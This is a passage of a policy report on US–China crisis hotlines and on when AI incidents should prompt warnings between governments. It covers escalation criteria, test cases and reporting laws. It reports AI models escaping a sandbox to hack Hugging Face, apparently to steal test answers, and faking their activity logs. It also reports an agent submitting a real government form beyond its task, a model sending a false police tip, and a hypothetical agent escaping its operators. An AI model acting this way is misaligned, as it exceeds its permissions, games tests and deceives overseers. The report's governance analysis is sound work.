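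Silence is also useful to Beijing. Wang Xue of Nanjing University writes that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure", and presents this as a way to prevent accidental escalation. The other side may be more careful if it is unsure what China will do next. An early conversation would reduce that uncertainty, and people in China might see it as giving in. Chinese military writing since about 2000 has treated crises partly as opportunities to improve one's position, and the 2020 edition of the PLA's *Science of Military Strategy* advises using unavoidable crises for political ends.

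Beijing has sent similar signals to others. It suspended a hotline with Taiwan in 2016, after voters there elected a president less keen on unification. In August 2023 it ignored calls from the Philippines during a dispute at sea, but by the following spring it had agreed to a new naval hotline with Vietnam, with which it had good relations.

Many Chinese scholars also think hotlines treat only a symptom. Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie, of the PLA's National Defence University, argue that such measures can neither guarantee a timely solution nor address the deeper conflict between the two sides. Beijing blames that conflict on Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests", above all Taiwan. It believes procedures for handling the next collision would make an unacceptable situation easier to live with.

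Hu Bo of Peking University adds that Washington and Moscow were roughly equal in military power, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly says that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. China's nuclear forces have grown a great deal, so this objection may weaken.

Not all of these scholars oppose hotlines. Hu Bo has called for a hotline between theatre commands, and another Chinese scholar, Liu Mei, has called for one between the two coast guards.

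### The American reply

American officials mostly think of a hotline as a safety device that both sides need, whoever is to blame. Their model is the Moscow link, which Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger called "invaluable in major crises" in 1983. After the balloon incident, Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, told the Senate that the unanswered calls were "really dangerous". He accused Beijing of opening and closing channels to show pleasure or displeasure.

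The American record is a partial answer to the argument about speeding. The United States kept flying its patrols through more than twenty years of unanswered calls, so its willingness to fly seems to depend little on whether Beijing picks up. This evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody knows how many more flights there would have been with a reliable line.

A caller who gets no answer also has to guess what the silence means. China Brief argues that Beijing's silences are deliberate, and that its leaders leave calls unanswered when they see no immediate threat of escalation and answer when they are worried. But the slow approvals and cautious officials it also describes would produce the same silence without anybody intending a signal, and an American general whose call goes unanswered cannot tell which explanation is right. If B's leaders got no answer on the night of the port accident,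 they would probably assume the worst.

Washington also uses contact as a signal. It cancelled Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon in the same days that it was complaining about Wei's refusal to talk. Chen advises keeping the hotline for real emergencies. That seems sensible, because if one side uses the line mainly to limit the damage from its own operations, the other will see it as a way of escaping the consequences.

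### Calls that got through

The clearest success came in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese officials feared that President Trump would start a conflict with China before the November election. Milley called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, and assured him that no attack was coming. He called again in January 2021, after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable, and the two talked for over an hour.

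Freeman and McFarland partly credit the 2020 call to unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts, known as Track 2, through which the Pentagon had learned of China's fears. Milley therefore knew what he needed to say. Taking such a call is risky for Americans too. When the conversations became public, some Republicans accused Milley of undermining the president and demanded his dismissal, although he testified that senior defence officials had known about the conversations.

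China Brief's explanation fits these calls, since Beijing was frightened and it answered. It fits 2022 less well, when Beijing didn't answer even though Chinese missiles were landing near Taiwan and both governments took the danger seriously. Beijing may instead answer when the caller has information it wants. In 2020 it badly wanted to know what Trump intended, whereas in 2001 and 2023 the Americans had the questions. The Belgrade bombing doesn't fit this explanation, because Beijing presumably wanted to know why its embassy had been hit. With so few cases, several explanations will fit most of them.

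At least six hotlines between China and India connect battalion and brigade commanders at flashpoints along the disputed border, which is about 2,100 miles long. The officers can talk immediately about a patrol or a scuffle, and China Brief says these are the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. The subject is narrow and local, so a commander can discuss it without appearing to make policy. Some of these lines already existed in June 2020, but they did not prevent the hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley that killed at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers.

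The space line between Washington and Beijing, dating from 2015, is another narrow channel. According to Zhao, an American operations centre can use it to warn its Chinese counterpart of an imminent satellite collision without going through the foreign ministry or an embassy.

### The maritime talks

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, is the oldest of the military arrangements. It resembles the annual review under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement but lacks that agreement's rules of conduct. Officers from both sides meet in working groups during the year and then at an annual session, where they review recent encounters between their ships and aircraft. Since 2014 the two sides have also had a non-binding memorandum on safe behaviour in such encounters, and they review compliance with it each year.

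The maritime talks have survived, with gaps. The Chinese delegation stayed away in 2020 because of a disagreement over the agenda, and Beijing cancelled the 2022 round after Pelosi's visit. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed in California to restore military contacts, and the talks resumed the following April. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) reports that Austin spoke to Dong Jun that same month.

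Military talks seem to have resumed mainly because the two leaders wanted better relations, and such talks are a visible way to show it. Freeman and McFarland find the same pattern after earlier crises, in which China breaks off contact, waits, and then negotiates quite willingly, sometimes on new mechanisms for the next crisis. Scheduled talks also suit the Chinese system because delegates know the agenda months ahead and arrive with positions their superiors have approved, so they don't have to improvise.

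It is much less clear that the talks make encounters safer. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. American officials reported a sharp fall around the time of the California summit, months before the maritime talks resumed, so an order from China's leaders is a more likely cause than the talks. Green remembers a maritime agreement of the late 1990s, apparently this one, that was also supposed to let the American commander in the Pacific quickly reach his Chinese counterpart, but he said "it didn't work."

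### Military contacts in 2025 and 2026

The restored contacts suffered another setback in November 2024, when Dong refused to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the refusal as the first breakdown in a year. A year later, Dong met Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, who announced that the two countries would set up channels "to deconflict and de-escalate". Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual that was unlikely to have any practical effect.

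Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, spoke by telephone in 2024 with the head of China's Southern Theatre Command. Around the start of September 2026, at a conference in Victoria, Canada, he met Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, in person for the first time. Sputnik, the Russian news agency, reported that both men considered open channels between senior officers important for avoiding misjudgement. No standing line between theatre commands seems to have followed.

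A U.S.-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. According to the Pentagon's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), a senior civilian official and a Chinese senior colonel discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The Pentagon calls the group annual, but the two countries set it up in 2020, and Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) describes the November meeting as the fourth.

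The two armed forces promised a memorandum on crisis communication in September, but neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, and that negotiators hoped to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen. If the report is right, Washington is an obstacle as well as Beijing.

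The maritime talks took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Xi and Trump were in Shenzhen. According to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), the officers reviewed the rules for encounters and discussed topics for 2027. An unnamed Chinese military expert in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that emergency response mechanisms could keep unexpected incidents from escalating, an argument close to the American one for hotlines. Both the talks and the comment came while relations were good, so they are weak evidence of what either side would do in a crisis.

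### What applies to an AI channel

The two governments' AI channel will probably connect civilian agencies, and some of the military's reasons for silence don't apply to them. The speeding argument, that a hotline encourages risk-taking, applies least. American patrols are deliberate, and Washington can choose to fly more of them. The freight company in country A had probably never heard of the hotline, and it didn't release its agent in the belief that a hotline would make an accident less harmful. A message could still be false, which is a reason to read it and check what it says.

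The objection about root causes is also much weaker in the port case than in the case of a surveillance flight. Governments cannot settle on a call whether the flight should have happened. In the port case, both governments want the cranes working again and the copies of the agent shut down, and their engineers can do this without agreeing about Taiwan.

But civil servants would face almost the same problem of authority. Chinese civil servants work under the same Party leadership as military officers, and an official who tells Washington that a Chinese model has escaped its operators would be admitting a national embarrassment to a rival. Written messages in a form leaders have approved in advance would help, as they do at the nuclear risk reduction centres. Freeman and McFarland also take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text line that lets the recipient confirm receipt without formally replying.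 A junior official could then at least tell B that somebody in A had read its question.

States could easily start using silence as a signal in AI too. After the United States indicted Chinese military hackers in May 2014, China suspended its part in a joint working group on cyber security. An American accusation of AI theft, or new controls on chip exports, could have the same effect. The AI dialogue also began as part of the trade talks, and the September summit extended the tariff truce by only two months, according to ABC News. It would be safer to agree beforehand that accident warnings will continue when other talks stop.

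The effect of secrecy is harder to judge. If Beijing thinks it is behind in AI, it may want to hide how its systems fail, as it hides details of its nuclear forces. But the country that is behind also has more to learn from the other's warnings. If Beijing tends to answer when it wants information, the channel would work best when an American system has caused trouble in China, and worst when a Chinese system has caused trouble in the United States.

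Americans can also leave messages unanswered. In 2021, China's space station twice moved to avoid Starlink satellites, owned by the American company SpaceX. China complained to the United Nations, and its foreign ministry later said Chinese officials had e-mailed the American side several times without a reply. Washington said it had seen no significant risk of a collision and would have warned Beijing if it had. As with the port, the hazard came from a private company, and the two governments disagreed about whether it had been serious enough to report.

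## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning

The argument over the satellites was about a threshold, and the two governments have not agreed on one for AI either. Bessent speaks of "serious incidents", but neither side has published criteria for what counts as serious. Legislators and researchers have written several definitions, mostly for other purposes, and the port case would qualify under some but not others.

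### Definitions of an AI incident

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, separates incidents from hazards. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and an AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) set higher bars because their definitions decide when a company must report. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare all three in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, the longer companion to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

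Two proposals deal directly with the United States and China. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, gives provisional recommendations from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It focuses on emergencies, so it leaves out slow-onset problems such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job. A short policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, sets much lower thresholds.

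| Definition | What has to happen | Would the port count on the first night? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | An AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Yes |
| OECD hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an incident | Yes, even before the cranes stop |
| EU "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not, if the cranes can restart |
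| SB 53 "critical safety incident" | One of four events, three of which require actual harm | Probably not, because nobody is hurt |
| Karson and Koh | A discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Probably, while the copies are active |
| The bilateral memo | Death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or over an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, from about three in the morning |

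The two definitions that would probably exclude the port incident are also the only two with legal force. This is not a fault in the laws, since their drafters were not trying to stop one state from misreading another. But it means that Washington and Beijing cannot simply borrow a statutory definition to decide when to warn each other.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* also provides a standard format for describing incidents, with 29 criteria, and lets each country decide how to respond. It would help states keep a shared record of past accidents, but it does not specify which accidents should prompt a call.

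### What California's law requires

The best-known numbers in SB 53 are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and more than $1 billion in property damage. They are not the threshold for reporting an incident. In the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, they define "catastrophic risk". A "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, is any of these:

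- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

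The law's large minimums apply only to its clause on catastrophic risk. One injured person is enough if the cause is loss of control or stolen model weights. Gomez and colleagues say this in one passage, but in another they write that a single death falls far below the minimums, which is wrong in those two cases.

They also take their wording on stolen weights from the chapter that protects whistleblowers, which also covers property damage. The theft clause in the chapter that requires companies to report incidents mentions only death and bodily injury, so it would not require a report if thieves copied a frontier model and used it to empty bank accounts.

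Only the clause on deception can apply without any harm. It would not cover the port incident, because the freight company's agent broke into someone else's computers but did not deceive its model's developer.

### The eight gates

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight. An official works through the eight criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to act together, "alert" means other governments should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

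1. **Cause.** Did an AI system help to cause the incident? A confident "no" leads to a discard. If the evidence is thin, the case stays open while officials look for more.
2. **Scope.** Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as defence? As written, the framework excludes nothing.
3. **Emergency.** Has an AI system given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has somebody stolen the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the theft is contained? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? Any "yes" means escalate at once, whether or not there has been harm.
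4. **Pattern.** Has a related incident happened recently? The window is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar kind of deployment and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If so, officials add up the harm.
5. **Severity.** Officials place the harm in ten categories, from physical injury to privacy, and score each from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 in any category means escalate.
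6. **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two countries means escalate. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if stopping it requires action in another country or if it is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Permanence.** Does irreversible damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Would the event have scored 4 or 5 if nobody had averted it, and could the same failure affect systems elsewhere? Two "yes" answers lead to an alert, and anything else to a discard.

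For the permanence gate, officials estimate a number D between 0 and 1, the share of conditions before the incident that nobody can recover. They estimate it separately for stopping the process, regaining control, restoring the technology, and restoring institutions and public trust. If control is permanently lost, D is also 1 for both kinds of restoration. The total damage is (C × N × D) + R, where C is the cost per person or organisation affected, N is how many there are, and R is the cost of reaching a new normal. Officials could not know all these values on the first night, so they use only the highest value of D consistent with the early reports. This follows an argument from environmental economics that when damage may be permanent and the facts are uncertain, it is worth paying something to keep options open until more is known.

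### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues then ran ten incidents through the gates:

| Incident | Result | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries (September 2025) | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children (January 2026) | Escalate | Spread |
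| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts (from 2025) | Escalate | Spread |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made articles and videos (2024–2026) | Escalate | Severity |
| The Pravda network of websites planted Russian propaganda for AI models to train on (from December 2024) | Escalate | Severity |
| Moltbook, a network for AI agents, left a database exposed (January 2026) | Alert | Near miss |
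| An AI agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code (February 2026) | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot (November 2025) | Discard | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza (2024) | Discard | Military |
| A user whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged carried out a school shooting in Canada (February 2026) | Discard | AI not a cause |

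Only four of the five escalations are separate, because the Pravda network is part of the Russian campaign. More importantly, three of the ten results do not follow from the written rules. For example, the Israeli targeting systems were excluded as military, although the scope gate excludes nothing. That case would almost certainly have escalated if it had continued, because Gomez and colleagues gave it the maximum severity rating.

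The ricin case should have stayed open. The accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed any use of AI, but this was too little to confidently rule out AI involvement. In a variant where an AI system was confirmed to have helped make the poison, the case escalated immediately. The result therefore depended entirely on a chat history that Indian investigators or OpenAI might hold.

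In the hostile agent case, the assessment records that the developer could still intervene, but nobody had identified the operator or even the underlying model, so no developer had confirmed this. Read literally, the emergency gate would have triggered a warning to foreign governments about a nasty blog post. The assessors were right to ignore the gate, but a duty officer with only the written rules might not dare to.

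The route to escalation is also somewhat unclear in other cases. According to the main text, the severity gate caught the Grok images, but in the appendix they have a combined severity of only 3 and escalate because they spread to at least twelve jurisdictions.

The same team wrote the gates, chose the incidents and scored them, and nobody had decided in advance which of the ten should escalate. The exercise therefore cannot show how often the framework is right, though it did a good job of showing where the wording fails. Gomez and colleagues want exercises with governments and companies. A good version would give officials from several countries the written rules and only the facts known on the first day, then compare their answers.

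### How rules miss incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* identifies four patterns in existing rules that lead to missed incidents. The longer paper lists three of them as patterns and the fourth as a separate finding.

One mistake is waiting for confirmed harm before issuing a warning. A developer may detect the theft of its model's weights but can't see what the thief does with them. By the time somebody connects an attack to the stolen model, it is probably too late to contain it. Waiting would do the most damage between rival states, because a late explanation also looks like an excuse.

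Rules that assess each incident alone miss harm that builds up across incidents. Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, but no single image would have concerned a foreign ministry. In the port example, harm would build up similarly if the same agent software had disrupted two smaller ports earlier in the month. Spotting the pattern would be difficult because someone would need to have all three reports.

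Legal wording can also be too hard to apply in a hurry. Under the EU definition, an official may have to decide whether an incident infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. American and Chinese officers would agree more easily on hours of disruption or the number of ports affected than on a legal concept.

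The remaining pattern is treating a continuing condition as an event. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental distress. Harm of this kind is always present in many countries, so the spread gate would trigger escalation every week. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest setting a baseline and escalating only when the rate or scale changes enough, much as banks do with fraud. That approach is sensible for regulators, but Karson and Koh are right to keep slow harms out of an emergency channel. Officials can discuss them at the scheduled dialogue.

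### The port at the gates

Suppose that the freight company has told A's government what happened. An AI system was the cause, and freight is in scope. The result then depends mostly on who can stop the copies:

| What A knows | Where the case ends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm that the copies can be shut down | Emergency | Escalate |
| The developer can stop the copies, but the port will be closed for days and officials score the harm 4 | Severity | Escalate |
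| The developer can stop the copies without help from abroad, but has not finished, and the harm is limited and reversible | Spread | Alert |
| The copies are gone and the cranes are running, but other ports use the same flawed software and the agent could have closed them | Near miss | Alert |
| The copies are gone and the flaw exists only at this port | Near miss | Discard |

Whether an incident belongs in the top row can depend on where the agent's model runs. The developer can cut off an agent that uses the developer's own service, but not copies running on downloaded weights. Because that is also true of well-behaved agents on downloaded weights, the emergency gate would work better if it tested whether the system was acting outside its operators' direction and whether anybody could stop it.

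B's officials have a worse problem, because they see an intrusion but don't know that AI is involved. Until they find out, they can't establish that the incident meets the requirement on cause. The India–Pakistan agreement has the same weakness, since it covers only accidents with nuclear weapons.

The bottom row shows the larger gap. A could correctly discard the case while B's admirals were still discussing a response, because none of the gates covers the risk that B will mistake the accident for an attack. Gomez and colleagues considered intent and dropped it, partly because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours. That is a good reason not to make A prove what it intended, but A can usually judge how the event looks to B. An AI channel between rivals should therefore require A to send a message whenever one of its systems, or one run by its companies, has done something that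 B could reasonably take for a hostile act. Article 5 of the 1971 US–Soviet agreement comes close to this. It requires each side, in unexplained nuclear incidents, to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions, and it allows either side to send or request information.

### Warning before there is harm

Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm is confirmed when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. Escaped AI copies with logins to two more ports fit these conditions quite well, though the harm might not be irreversible.

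An early warning is also evidence of good faith, an advantage they do not discuss. A government planning to attack B's ports would be unlikely to tell B beforehand which accounts to block. The same details are weaker evidence if B receives them after the cranes have stopped.

The main argument against early warning is that first reports are often wrong, and a false one can cause the alarm it was meant to prevent, since B may have noticed nothing until A's message arrived. A short message that separates what A knows from what it suspects would reduce this risk, and A can correct it later. On balance, the case for early warning is strong for escaped systems and for incidents that resemble an attack. For most other incidents, A can wait until harm is confirmed, because a delay of a day or two would do B little harm.

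It is harder to decide whether states should always have to report stolen model weights, as they must the four diseases in the Health Regulations. Karson and Koh include theft by third parties among the shared risks, but on the first day the victim seldom knows who the thief is. Suppose an American company has a model stolen and Washington tells Beijing. If Chinese spies took it, they learn that the company has noticed. If criminals took it, Beijing learns that a copy of a leading American model may be for sale.

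The duty would also fall mostly on the United States, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their best models, and published models can't be stolen. Washington would probably accept an always-notify rule only for weights that have clearly reached criminals or terrorists and that it can no longer hope to recover quietly. Gomez and colleagues want earlier notification, but a stricter rule that officials ignored would be even less useful.

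AI help with a biological or chemical weapon is a better candidate for a warning. Neither government wants terrorists to succeed, and a message can describe the danger without revealing much about the model. But the ricin case suggests that police should have some evidence that AI made a difference before a government sends a warning. Otherwise, every suspect with a chatbot account would trigger one.

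### Too many alerts or too few

Lower triggers catch more real emergencies but also produce more needless messages. Suppose a missed warning does 99 times as much harm as a needless one. State A should then send a message whenever the chance that state B needs it exceeds 1%, since 0.01 × 99 equals 0.99 × 1. But about 99 in 100 messages sent near that threshold would be needless, and B's officers would soon stop reading them carefully. That would make the next real warning less useful, so the threshold has to be higher than 1%.

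Under the bilateral memo's thresholds, the number of warnings could grow quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) mentions a fraud in which criminals used AI to take $25.6 million. That is 128 times the memo's threshold for losses, but it hardly calls for an urgent message between governments. A single death, however, would not meet the threshold for casualties. By April 2026, the numbering in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, had passed 1,370, but few of those entries would interest a duty officer in another country.

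The nuclear risk reduction centres could handle thousands of messages a year because their officers knew what each format meant and could see at once when something unusual arrived. Separating "escalate" messages from "alert" messages could make unusual AI incidents just as easy to spot, as long as alerts wait until morning for technical staff to read.

Near misses belong in the routine messages or the scheduled dialogue. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely succeed both in helping people learn from accidents and in punishing those responsible, because people who expect a fine keep quiet. The same applies to governments, so A will describe its near misses only if B does not use them against it.

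### Military systems

The EU AI Act does not cover systems built for defence and national security. After their test excluded the most serious case in the set, Gomez and colleagues recommended that officials at least record severe military incidents and refer them elsewhere.

It would be a serious mistake for a warning agreement between the United States and China to exclude military AI altogether, because a drone that strays under faulty software is far more likely to look like an attack than a jammed port would. Neither military will describe its software to the other, but the first message doesn't require that. The sender could report only that a system has malfunctioned, where it is, and that nobody ordered its actions. The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September would be a natural place for such a rule.

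### Where the line falls between states

The ten incidents look different when judged only by whether Washington should have warned Beijing, or the reverse. The Grok images were a matter for regulators and police, and no government could have mistaken them for an attack. The Canadian shooting raised the question of when a company should call the police. Moltbook came closer to warranting a warning. Researchers got into its database in under three minutes and found about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, some of which could make payments. If criminals had used the tokens against Chinese banks, Chinese officials would have wanted to know quickly. Moltbook closed the hole within hours, so a technical notice between response teams would have been enough.

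The espionage campaign shows why it matters who receives a warning. Anthropic is American, so Washington would owe a warning under Bessent's formula, which covers incidents involving "its models". The countries under attack needed that warning, but a message to Beijing would have been an accusation, because China was the suspected sponsor. Karson and Koh would handle clearly adversarial, state-attributed attacks through other channels, and that rule would also cover the Russian campaigns. The word "clearly" matters because on the night of the port accident, B suspects an attack but cannot prove one. If suspicion alone ruled out the channel, B would lose it just when it needed to ask.

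None of the ten required one government to urgently tell another that an accident was not an attack. The nearest recent example did not involve AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and its chief executive had to say publicly that this was not a cyberattack. The gate on cause would have excluded this incident. But officials in an affected country could not have known in the first hour whether AI was responsible, and knowing would have made little difference to what they needed to hear.

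## How a company's report reaches its own government

CrowdStrike could rule out an attack quickly because it knew which update it had just sent out. A government usually lacks such knowledge and can warn another state only of what it has heard. The first to know about an AI accident is usually the company that runs the system or the organisation the system has harmed. As of December 2026, American law often doesn't require the company to tell anyone. EU law gives it between two and 15 days to report, and Chinese law gives it hours but seems to cover mainly harm inside China.

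### From detection to a foreign capital

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models found a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said its models were responsible.

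If the target had been a Chinese bank, Washington might have had nothing to tell Beijing during those five days, even with a good hotline. There may also have been earlier signs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so a government that passed on the company's first account could have passed on false information. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. That accident did cross a border, and nobody had disclosed it.

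Anthropic's disclosures in October show similar delays. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, once in May and 19 times in August. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, so even a requirement to report within 24 hours of detection would have shortened it by only days.

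After detection, a warning still has to pass through five steps:

1. The company works out that its own system was responsible.
2. Its lawyers decide whether the law requires a report.
3. The company sends the report to the authority that the law names.
4. That authority passes it to officials who deal with foreign governments.
5. Those officials get permission to send some version of it abroad.

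### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | In force | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | Protection for the company | Passing it abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Exempt from public-records requests; no immunity | Federal and state bodies only |
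| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Large frontier developers | A state office | 72 hours | Modelled on California's | No express route |
| US federal demand | Since October 2026, with no statute behind it | AI developers | White House task force; process still in preparation | "Immediately" | Agencies advised to limit liability for 12 months | No published rule |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Confidentiality; a report is not an admission of fault | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
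| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Depends on delayed rules for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | Confidentiality | Allowed under a confidentiality agreement |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | Since November 2025 | Network operators | Cyberspace office, sector regulator or police | 1 to 4 hours | Lighter or no penalty for prompt reporting | No published procedure |

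In the port case, the three American rules and the EU code put the duty to report on the model's developer, so the freight company would not have to report to anyone under them. China's measures do cover ordinary companies.

### The United States

Under SB 53, a company files a short report giving the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, so a victim such as Hugging Face could in principle alert the state directly. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The usual interval is three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

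Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the legislative committee on privacy, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. The legal position is less certain than Snow's answer suggests. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) think each condition in the clause on deceptive models is open to argument, although the attack probably does not meet all of them. They also point out that New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, so an accident that California's law does not cover will usually fall outside the other two as well.

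A company that reports an incident under SB 53 reports it to California's emergency office, which may forward the report to the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not name foreign governments among the permitted recipients. This is reasonable, since American states do not run foreign policy, but it adds a step before another country can be told, and the company may already have taken 15 days to report. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, a restriction the two find hard to understand when the subject is national security.

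In September, Merken and Scarcella (*Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026) found no federal law that generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but damage that an agent does to somebody else's systems may not matter to investors. An executive order of June 2026 imposed no formal duties on developers and did not take up the idea of a national reporting standard, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Also in June, a bill that would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities reached the House (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

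The White House then acted without a new law. On 9 October, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported this. The task force called the step a national security obligation, not a voluntary one, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, as *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) noted. A few days later it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design the reporting process. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a timetable that runs into early 2027.

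Also in October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for accidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-proof logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause, and report incidents and near misses to all three agencies. The practices apply even if an accident harmed nobody outside the company, so they would have covered the incident with the visa forms.

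The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, seems the natural place for companies to report incidents, but it cannot require them to. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with five laboratories, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, an industry website. CAISI may therefore not learn that a model has escaped, even if it knows the model's weaknesses well.

Companies have also received mixed signals about what will happen if they report. Michael threatened AI laboratories with export controls if they do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. In mid-November, the task force reportedly advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report serious incidents, but this claim needs better confirmation because its source, Emergent's *White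 House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, is a news item on a software vendor's website. On 3 December, the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge companies' controls on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Given these signals, a company lawyer could reasonably advise waiting. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

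### The European Union

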